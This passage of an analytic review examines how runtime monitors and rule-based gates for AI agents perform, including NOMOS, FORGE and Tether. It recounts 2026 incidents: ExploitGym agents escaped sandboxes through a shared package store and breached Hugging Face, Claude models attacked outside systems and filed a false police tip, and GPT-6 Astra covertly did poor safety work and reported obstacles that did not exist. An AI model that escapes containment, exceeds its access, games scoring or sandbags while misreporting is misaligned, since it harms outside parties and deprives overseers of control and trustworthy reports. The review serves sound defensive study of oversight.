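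The same study also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers and must ask permission before changing anything. In 52.5% of these runs, the user gave explicit permission before a change. Agent runs can therefore contain the history that such rules need, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks. A dataset with both that history and labelled attacks would allow a much better test. The researchers propose recording 12 fields for each event, including the time, an identifier for any approval, the source of the data and the state before and after.

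### Runs that need a judgement about content

Even a complete record of who edited what would not show whether an agent inserted a malicious change into a file it was allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that no formal monitor can check 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs, which require a model to inspect the content.

According to the paper, these percentages describe runs that can be replayed but were left out of the main test, so they are not shares of all the runs in each collection. The paper gives no counts and does not separate harmful runs from harmless ones. The percentages therefore can't be combined with the 100% recall to work out how many attacks Tether would catch overall.

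For another group of runs, Tether can only block a whole type of activity. Sistla and colleagues added rules that forbid all background processes and all database use, and report that these rules cover "another" 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of LinuxArena runs. The wording suggests that these are shares of the same runs left out of the main test. They can't be shares of the full public release of MonitoringBenchHonest, because the main test used 38% of it and the three groups would then add up to more than 100%.

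The second pair of figures could also refer only to the left-out runs that don't need a judgement about content. If so, the blanket rules cover about 26% and 56% of all the left-out runs. Either way, some runs belong to neither group, and the paper doesn't explain what happens to them.

The ability to block these runs is much weaker than the ability to judge them. A rule against all database use would stop an attack on a database, but it would also stop the refund agent from looking up an order. Sistla and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the blanket rules. They suggest that Tether could ask the user instead, which would leave the judgement to a person.

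The share of cases that depend on content varies between benchmarks. In STAC, it is about 29%. R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, includes many cases of bad advice, misinformation and privacy leaks. The five general rules flagged only 23.6% of its unsafe records, along with 16.3% of its safe ones. These figures don't predict the share at a particular company.

They also don't show that a language model would judge the remaining cases well. Sistla and colleagues report no results for auto mode on the runs they left out. Kucukkurt and Elasky had six models judge every run in MonitoringBenchHonest, but don't report separate results for runs that required a judgement about content.

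### What offline replay cannot show

Replaying old runs allows every monitor to be tested on the same actions, but the agent can't react to a block. After a monitor blocks a step, the rest of the recording still shows what happened when the step went ahead. In live use, the agent might give up, find a safe alternative or try another harmful action, as Ray's experiments with a live agent showed.

A catch in a replay is a chance to prevent harm, while a false positive is an interruption with unknown consequences. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* found that its rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 17.7%, so a recorder that could block actions would have had a chance to intervene in time. But the rules reacted to broad types of action, so some of the early warnings may have concerned legitimate parts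 of the task, and blocking those would not necessarily have stopped the attack.

Replay also leaves out the user, so it can't measure how often users would approve an unexpected change to a protected file or how carefully they would read the question. Whether Tether should ask about such a change depends on both.

The recorded agents are also getting old. The detailed AgentDojo results use GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the MonitoringBenchHonest runs use Claude Opus 4.5. Kucukkurt and Elasky limited their agent to one tool call at a time to match the original attacks, and note that newer models often issue several at once. A newer agent might make fewer careless mistakes, which would lower false-positive rates, or carry out attacks that are harder to recognise.

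These limits matter less for asynchronous monitors, because a replay closely resembles their real work as long as the recording contains everything they would normally see. Tether and auto mode are both designed to intervene, so a replay leaves out part of how they work.

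## Do the written rules match the policy people intended?

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, even when that isn't what the organisation wanted. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200, except for faulty goods, but the written rule leaves out the exception. The recorder will then hold up every refund above $200 for faulty goods.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, researchers wrote a rule to stop an airline's agent from mispricing bags or removing them against policy. The rule blocked 42 changes in their tests, but the benchmark's correct solution makes 40 of those same changes.

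### From a policy document to executable rules

Most companies write their policies in prose, and turning them into rules by hand takes an engineer's time. NOMOS uses a language model to do most of that work. Yu and colleagues tested it mainly on τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench), which includes written policies for its airline and retail agents.

NOMOS splits the document into clauses. A model small enough to run on a company's own computers (Gemma 4 26B) then proposes rules for each clause. The model picks a condition from a list that people prepared beforehand, such as "the ticket is basic economy", and the tools it applies to, rather than writing code freely. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a ban on the flight-change tool whenever the reservation is basic economy. The model can only propose rules that block something when a condition holds, because in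 earlier trials with freely worded rules, some came out reversed and blocked what the policy allowed.

The model goes through the policy five times, proposing rules each time. Ordinary code checks each rule against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or discards those that could not work. NOMOS then merges duplicates and drops rules that appeared in fewer than half of the passes. The remaining rules go to the runtime gate, which checks each tool call without a model.

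| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rules, all five attempts | 79 | 53 |
| Discarded as unworkable | 24 | 2 |
| Discarded as minority proposals | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

Most of the drop from 79 rules to 10 came from removing duplicates, but the bad rules could have done a lot of damage. Under the retail policy, the agent must first authenticate the customer by looking up an email address or a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past that step. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting the two tools. Other proposed rules required the customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status, or required authentication in the airline system, which has no tool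 for it.

Yu and colleagues also switched off all the checks on a separate batch of proposals. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not have worked. A more powerful model made two of the same types of mistake, so better extraction alone probably won't remove the need for checks.

### Workable rules with the wrong meaning

These checks establish that a rule can operate, not that it is correct. In a trial on a telecom policy, one rule passed every check despite reversing the clause it came from. The clause said to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request", but the rule banned sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one.

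Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rules on recordings of an agent that had worked without them. In runs where the agent completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition was correct for the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The error was in applying the condition to the payment request tool, and removing the whole rule would have removed a useful protection.

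Replay doesn't catch every wrong rule. The airline's policy lets a basic-economy passenger move to a better cabin on the same flights, but the basic-economy rule blocks this along with every other change. NOMOS didn't flag the rule because it flags a rule for a given tool only if the rule would refuse at least 90% of that tool's calls in successful runs, and this one would refuse a smaller share.

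Yu and colleagues had written a second set of rules by hand to measure violations independently, and it contained the same mistake. They compared the two sets on 228 airline calls that NOMOS would refuse, and the handwritten rules refused all 228. Because both sets misread the policy on cabin upgrades in the same way, their agreement doesn't show that those refusals were right.

Missing rules can go undetected for the same reason. The retail policy restricts where a refund may be sent and forbids exchanging an item for itself. NOMOS had no rules for these restrictions, and at first the handwritten set didn't either. When Yu and colleagues added rules for both to the handwritten set, the measured violation rate with NOMOS running rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed.

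### Results, and a language model doing the same job

Even so, NOMOS greatly reduced violations. In the airline tests, 66.3% of the agent's database changes broke the policy without NOMOS, compared with 2.6% with it. In retail, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The size of the drop depends partly on how one reads the policy. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% in airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% in retail. All these figures cover only the clauses in the handwritten set.

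Yu and colleagues also rebuilt a rival design, PolicyGuard, in which a language model reads the conversation and judges each proposed change. The airline results were:

| | NOMOS | Language-model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average task success | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Success on all five attempts at a task | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Mean time per run | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
| Model calls for checking, 250 runs | 0 | 347 |

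Neither difference in task success was statistically significant. The verifier made runs 74% longer, while a NOMOS decision took about three microseconds. With a locally run model as the verifier, the rate of success on all five attempts fell to 16.0%, significantly below the rate for NOMOS.

Compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls, which incurred no fees on local hardware and cost $1.02 with a commercial model. These figures exclude the computers and the human work of preparing the list of conditions. Yu and colleagues don't give a price for the verifier's 347 calls. They built one of the two systems and only reimplemented the other, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison. The difference in the number of calls follows from the designs, though, and would grow with traffic.

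### What heavier formal checks add

FORGE also uses a language model to translate the policy, here into Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes two checks after the translation. A coverage check looks for requirements that have no rule, and a faithfulness check looks for rules that have no requirement behind them. Further analysis can find rules that contradict or duplicate each other. The paper states that its guarantee assumes a correct policy, so FORGE will permit an unsafe action if the rules permit it.

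*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) asks the user about ambiguities in the request, then writes the policy as a program and a contract, which lists conditions that must hold before and after the program runs. It tests the program and uses a verification tool called Nagini to prove mathematically that the program fulfils the contract.

The proof rules out a mismatch between program and contract. But language models write both from the same request, so both may omit the exception for faulty goods, and the proof would still succeed. The clarifying questions are therefore at least as important as the proof. If no user is available to answer them, the system picks the most plausible answers itself. A model also extracts the facts the program needs at run time, so a proven program can still act on a wrong fact.

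It isn't clear how often such translations go wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That task is quite different from translating a company's policy, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

### When blocking helps an agent finish

*Reason Less, Verify More* tested four handwritten gates on the airline tasks in τ²-bench. Before each change, a gate reads the database and checks the proposed call against one part of the policy:

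- The agent may cancel a booking only if the fare, booking time, insurance and flights already taken make it eligible.
- Changes to bags must match the passenger's allowance.
- The number of passengers on a booking cannot change.
- The agent must read a record before it changes it.

The airline's tools carry out any properly formed request, even one that the policy forbids. An agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable booking, receive no error and tell the customer that the cancellation went through. When the researchers ran GPT-4o mini without gates, 78% of its failures were silent in this way. A gate refuses the forbidden request and returns a reason, so the agent can try something else.

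With the gates, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts at 26% of tasks, up from 8%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once, and the true gain could be close to zero.

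A gate can succeed where a reminder of the policy may not. In one task, the user gives a false account of a booking to get a cancellation. Across several models and settings, agents without gates handled this correctly at most once in 16 attempts, because they believed the user. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16, because the cancellation gate used the booking record.

Some gates worked better than others. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked something, and the researchers credit it with nearly all of the improvement. This is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by only 2 points. Removing the faulty bag rule raised success by 3 points.

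FORGE had a similar but smaller effect. Average success across three leading models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's airline score fell slightly.

The airline tasks suit this kind of intervention because their tools don't enforce the policy, whereas the retail tools already refuse many forbidden requests. When *Reason Less, Verify More* added gates to eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A bug in one gate explains much of the drop, because it blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

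The other reason is that the correct outcome of an airline task is often to change nothing. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B made only 28 changes in 250 runs with NOMOS but passed 117 of the runs, so at least 89 passes involved no change. Blocking improves the score on such tasks even if the agent never finds an alternative. A company whose agents mostly have to make changes should expect a smaller benefit, and NOMOS did not significantly affect retail task success.

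### The "verifier tax"

In the study reported in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from it in their survey, that blocked agents turn to other unsafe routes, but the study doesn't support that explanation.

Sah and colleagues ran two fairly small models on τ-bench with and without a verifier. The verifier was the same language model that played the agent, not a set of fixed rules. It judged each proposed action, but after three rejections in a row the last proposal went ahead anyway, which happened in under 1.5% of runs. The table gives results without the verifier, then with a verifier that had the policy in its instructions.

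| Agent and tasks | Completed | Completed with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero before any actions were blocked. The verifier left it unchanged or raised it slightly, and overall completion barely changed. The study therefore shows that the verifier helped little, not that it did harm.

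The main violation was the use of made-up customer details. In the study's example, a customer hesitates to give identifying information, so the agent looks up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, and the system accepts it. This run had no verifier, so the agent can't have been reacting to a block. A verifier wouldn't have been expected to stop the lookup anyway, because its instructions required it to approve any tool that searches for a customer. The 94% figure, which comes from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, can hardly include these lookups, because about 94% of that model's retail runs contained made-up details and the verifier issued far too few rejections to have stopped most such attempts.

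The study is largely another case of rules that didn't match the intended policy. The instruction was meant to make the agent verify customers, but it let the agent verify an invented one. Sah and colleagues suggest a fixed rule that would accept an identifier only if it had appeared earlier in the session. The "tax" they measured directly was token use, which was 2.0 to 2.8 times as high for the full system of planner, agent and verifier as for the agent alone.

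Rules that forbid something the work requires provide better evidence that blocking can lower task success. To stop prompt injection in a simulated Slack workspace, NOMOS let the agent open links and post to channels only if the user had named them. Successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. If a user asks for a summary of the article Bob posted, for example, the agent has to open a link the user didn't name, just as it would if it followed an attacker's instruction. On travel tasks, where users usually name the hotel or restaurant they want, completion fell only from 75% to 70%. FORGE's rules on the origin of data also reduced completion of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

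Agents sometimes take another harmful route after a refusal, as they did in Ray's experiments. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, a user asked an agent to delete file 11, but NOMOS wrongly blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which nobody had asked it to do. NOMOS allowed this because the user's message contained a "1" as a list number.

### Testing a rule set

No program can determine for every possible rule set whether a given rule could ever fire, so organisations also have to test rules on examples. They can test coverage by going through the policy document and checking which clauses have a rule. NOMOS proposed rules from only six of the eight sections in the airline policy and eight of the 12 in the retail policy. Some of the other sections may contain nothing a rule could enforce, but a person has to read them to find out.

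The test cases can also have gaps in coverage. NOMOS requires confirmation before the airline's agent issues a travel certificate, but no successful recorded run included that action. The replay therefore can't show whether the rule would obstruct legitimate certificates, and Yu and colleagues report the rule as unobserved instead of counting it as a pass.

A tester can also damage the rules on purpose, for example by changing the $200 refund limit to $2,000, deleting the exception for faulty goods, or letting approval come after the payment. At least one test should fail after each change. If all the tests still pass, they would also miss the same mistake made by accident. Ravindran and Deochake did something similar when they removed ToolGuardian's rules on combinations of steps and found that its decisions got worse.

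The expected answers should come from someone who knows the policy but hasn't seen the rules. For the refund policy, this person might write a pair of cases that differ only in whether a $250 product was faulty, and another pair with refunds just below and just above the limit. The cases also need to be new. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested its gates on the same 50 tasks throughout and acknowledges that fresh tasks would be a cleaner test.

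A language model can help check handwritten rules, provided people investigate the disagreements. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 database changes that their handwritten rules had already classified. The classifications matched only about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements over clauses the rules were meant to cover, 30 were plain mistakes by the model, and three came from real gaps in the rules, which led to the two additions for retail. One disagreement remained unresolved.

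The other 43 came from different readings of the policy. In 24 of them, the readings differed on whether one "yes" from the customer covers a single change or every change the agent has just listed. The policy's wording doesn't settle this, so the airline would have to decide which it meant before anyone could write the correct rule.

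## What has monitoring caught and missed in real use?

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several accounts of how their own agents had misbehaved and how the companies found out. Monitoring can let harm through in four ways:

- Coverage: no monitor reads the activity.
- Judgement: a monitor reads the activity but doesn't recognise the problem.
- Delay: somebody finds the problem too late to prevent the harm.
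- Review: a warning reaches people who misjudge it or don't pass it on.

The table classifies the main failures and indicates whether an access rule, a fixed limit on what an agent can reach or do, could have prevented the harm. The entries in the last column are inferences, except OpenAI's own conclusion that its existing network rules were insufficient.

| Case | Where monitoring failed | Could an access rule have stopped it? |
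|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Coverage, after failures of review in May and June | The existing rules did not; stricter ones might have |
| Claude's attacks on outside systems during security tests, from January 2026 | Coverage and delay | Very probably, if the block on internet access had worked |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Delay, and probably coverage | Yes, a ban on submitting forms |
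| Astra's poor work on safety research, noticed in August 2026 | Judgement | No |

### Five months of watching OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its staff use has the best published record. In the five months to March 2026, it raised about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of runs, and none at the highest severity from a real conversation. Typically, the agent was too eager to finish what a user had asked for. OpenAI reported agents that worked around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, or wrote manipulative instructions to their own users. In one session, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with orders to delete login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like confusion than a serious attack. It had found no real case of sabotage, scheming or deliberately poor work.

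OpenAI's monitor caught every incident that employees reported, as well as some they had not, according to IT Brief Australia. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, so the monitor caught fewer than 1,000 real incidents at that level, but those test alerts show that it can recognise at least some staged misbehaviour.

An access rule could probably have prevented some of these incidents. For example, a list of permitted hosts, like the one Tether uses, would block an upload to an unknown site, but it would not stop an agent from sending its user manipulative messages, because the agent needs to be able to write to the user.

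### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July attack to ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without its usual production safeguards and relied on sandboxes with no direct internet access to contain them. But the agents could fetch software from an OpenAI-hosted package store. They used the store as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

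Agents had been leaving notes there since May, when some of the models were still in training. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records several warnings before the company understood what was happening:

| Date | Warning or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the board |
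| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashed the package store, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the store offline, revoked credentials and restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
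| 8–13 July | Agents rebuilt the board, regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asked whether the incident affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and connected them to the attack |

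The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Three days after Hugging Face announced the attack, a conventional security tool alerted OpenAI to a separate intrusion into its own research systems, and that alert finally led OpenAI to the agents.

METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym was scored. They had worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them as well. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete properly. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and by OpenAI's count, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

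OpenAI's monitors missed the attack because they did not run on these evaluations. At the time, they covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents. The incident therefore doesn't show whether the monitors would have recognized the attack, though the evidence would have been fairly plain to a monitor that read the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that it still wanted the solution. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join.

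OpenAI later ran its monitors on the recorded activity. It says that the system it had deployed by August would have caught the early signs and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim deserves some caution because OpenAI improved its monitors' recall for exactly this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The August system may therefore have had an advantage that no monitor had in July. METR did not check the claim, because OpenAI's investigation was outside its assignment. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a useful monitor would also have had to pick out the real intrusions among thousands of runs in which attacking something was the task.

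An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, responders already knew that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store as a message board and a way into the network, but the run continued. They may have thought this was normal for an evaluation about hacking. Monitoring the July runs would have closed the coverage gap, but the mistakes in May and June were failures of review.

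OpenAI found even earlier signs when it reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model. Agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and shared information without permission, and in some cases training had rewarded this behaviour. A monitor that tracked such trends could have warned OpenAI about the model before it reached the evaluation, even if no single agent run looked serious enough for an alert.

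On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then reached it by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package store. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access is not enough if agents can exploit a shared service that has its own access.

Stricter rules might have worked. In May, the agents wrote their notes with credentials that OpenAI had given them, so a read-only rule could have prevented that version of the board. By July, according to METR, agents could leave messages with only the permissions needed to install packages. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to give each agent a separate store or no store. After the attack, it removed the store from that research environment.

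Safeguards that OpenAI already used in its products might also have helped. In preliminary experiments, its auto-review feature would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run the company tested. Models were also less than 1% as likely to attack outside systems when they had the instructions and surrounding software used in production. OpenAI had left many of these safeguards out of ExploitGym because they would have made it a poorer measure of how dangerous the models could be.

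### How high coverage can hide a serious gap

OpenAI's March figure of over 99.9% monitoring coverage counted only internal coding agents. It excluded the ExploitGym runs, so it is consistent with OpenAI's failure to monitor the July evaluations.

Including them would hardly have changed the figure. Suppose coding agents completed 20 million runs and OpenAI monitored 99.9% of them. Adding 50,000 unmonitored evaluation runs would lower overall coverage only to about 99.65%. These numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic, since METR reports that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents.

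Such a figure counts every run equally, although some runs are far more dangerous than others. The evaluation agents were told to exploit software, had fewer safeguards than usual and, in some cases, could reason far more than OpenAI's products allow. A company could show the gap by reporting coverage separately for each type of activity. The sampling rates for Anthropic's internal traffic, which range from 100% down to 0.02%, look worse but are more informative in this respect.

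In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that monitoring agents' reasoning offers little practical protection, because detecting misbehaviour in one run is different from raising useful alerts across millions. The distinction is sound, and the response to the June alert shows that a warning can have no effect. But the July attack doesn't show that reasoning monitors fail at scale, because none was running on those evaluations.

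A later case at OpenAI is a better test of monitoring. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

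In that case, the monitor covered the agent's activity and correctly flagged it, and most of the delay came between the alert and the response. The agent had again found a gap in an access rule. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. The company learned of this escape within minutes, compared with more than a week in July, but one success doesn't establish what share of escapes the monitor would catch.

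### Anthropic's agents on other people's systems

Anthropic had a similar gap in monitoring. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It found three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real organisations, the earliest in April. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses on released models.

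SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes another incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the target of its exercise, then tried and failed eight times to leave the task. It then attacked an outsider's machine, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information.

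In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. A working block on internet access would very probably have prevented the attacks. Monitoring might have revealed the error after the first attack, but nobody discovered that attack for months.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases from its evaluations and internal use. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) lists four types: running commands on outside servers, submitting real forms, getting around restrictions on data, and bypassing limits on the agents' own web tools. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic classed most of them as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task, it worked around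 a restriction instead of stopping.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the server and ran the calculation there. An unreleased model lost access to a practice copy of a government form and then submitted the real one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

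On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as Anthropic had asked. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip from a supposed witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic interpreted the transcript as Claude producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), police found that the tip had been marked as spam in the site's records and never sent to investigators.

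Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after its AI model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

The delay was partly due to the order in which Anthropic reviewed its records. ITmedia reports that the review started with cybersecurity evaluations that should have had no internet access, and only later extended to tests on live websites. The tip was five days old when the review began, and Anthropic found it 67 days later. No monitor raised a timely alarm, probably because none covered the run, although one could also have checked the run without flagging it.

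Haiku's instructions forbade steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A gate that blocked every submission would have stopped the tip without checking whether it was true. It would also have stopped Haiku's accidental submissions, where the instruction existed but nothing outside the model enforced it. For the model with the practice form, a list of permitted sites would have been enough.

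The university case is harder because the agent could legitimately use the site. A list of permitted sites would have allowed the agent in, and a rule against exploiting the server would have required a way to tell an attack from an ordinary request.

Nobody can calculate the recall of Anthropic's monitors from these incidents, because the number of similar undiscovered cases is unknown. Auto mode's classifier caught 83% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's small sample, but that figure applies only to actions the classifier reads, not to evaluations with no classifier.

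Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a broader search, in which automated monitors read transcripts of recent evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations that used Anthropic's sandbox tooling, the monitors found no agent that had broken out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find agents that had exploited configuration errors. The strength of this result depends on the monitors' recall, and it covers only the problems they searched for. A search for sandbox escapes would miss a false tip from an agent that was allowed to browse.

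Anthropic has also built a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model aggressively tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Since the October cases, the company has also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring work.

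### Poor work that looked normal

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing bad work on safety and alignment tasks. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. A project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, until the researchers switched models.

OpenAI published its findings in November, and the blogger thezvi quotes them in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The company's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misaligned in most of the sessions that first worried the researchers, and in most of them Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do poor work.

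To measure the effect, OpenAI created pairs of coding tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, says the tasks in each pair had technically the same code and differed only in names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of a hidden list of requirements in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

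OpenAI then removed groups of runs to see which of them accounted for the difference:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Open refusals removed | 5 |
| Runs with an explicit decision to withhold help also removed | 4.7 |
| Runs with any sign of ethical doubt also removed | 0.75 |

These figures help explain why monitoring worked so poorly. Among the runs without an open refusal, explicit decisions to withhold help accounted for only 0.3 points of a five-point gap, even if a monitor found every one. Ethical doubt was a much stronger signal of poor work, though it may not have been the cause.

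Doubt is also too common to be a useful warning sign. In employees' everyday use, it appeared in 7.9% of Astra's reasoning on safety-related tasks, while an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user appeared in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests. A monitor that flagged every doubt would raise roughly 32 alerts for each explicit decision to withhold help. Some of the other 31 alerts might also involve poor work, but a reviewer would have to examine the work itself to find out.

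OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, because some safety tasks involve work such as training a model to evade monitors, and an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. Whatever the motive, the researchers risked concluding that a sound method did not work, because Astra did not refuse openly. An open refusal would have let them switch models at once.

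Judging from the published examples, access rules could not have prevented this behavior. In one example, Astra left a grading model's reasoning out of a data export and decided not to mention the omission. In another, it held back a repair that it thought would help an experiment on evading monitors. Neither required a forbidden tool call. A fixed test could have checked that the export contained everything requested, but someone would have had to write it for that particular task.

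OpenAI employees first noticed this behaviour, and a comparison between runs confirmed it. OpenAI is now developing new monitors for it. A single poor result on a hard task looks like a genuine failure. The evidence came from comparing what the model did when only the framing changed, as with the scheduling assistant that leaked the reason for a busy slot.

One of the more encouraging results from March was that OpenAI's monitor had flagged everything employees reported. That result is weaker now, because in August employees reported something the monitors had mostly missed. OpenAI's earlier finding of no deliberately poor work may still have been correct, since GPT-5.6 Sol, released later, showed no gap on the matched tasks. The matched tasks are better evidence for that finding than the absence of alerts is.

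## What can each approach prove to an outsider?

Most public knowledge of these incidents comes from the companies that ran the agents. Customers, auditors and regulators have to work from whatever records remain. A rule-based recorder can let them recheck individual decisions exactly. A production monitor can at best support a claim about how often something happens, and only if someone has measured how much the monitor misses.

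### What a decision record needs to hold

Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200 unless the goods are faulty, and the agent proposes to refund $250. A useful record of the decision might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 4,812, 3 November, 14:03:11 |
| Action and arguments | Refund $250 on order 7731 |
| Facts used, with sources | Goods faulty: no (returns database). Manager's approval: none (approvals system) |
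| Rule version | Refund policy, version 7 |
| Verdict | Refused, approval missing |
| Link to the log | Hash of entry 4,811 and hash of this entry |

*Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents, uses similar fields and also records the result of each condition, so a reader can see which one failed.

An action's arguments matter as much as its name. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to include the requested action but does not require its arguments, such as an email's recipient. From a log with only the required fields, an auditor could establish that the refund agent had sent an email, but not whether it went to the customer.

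### How chained hashes expose a later change

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Changing one character gives a different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find other data that gives the same one. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, the hash of each log entry covers its contents, its number and the hash of the entry before it:

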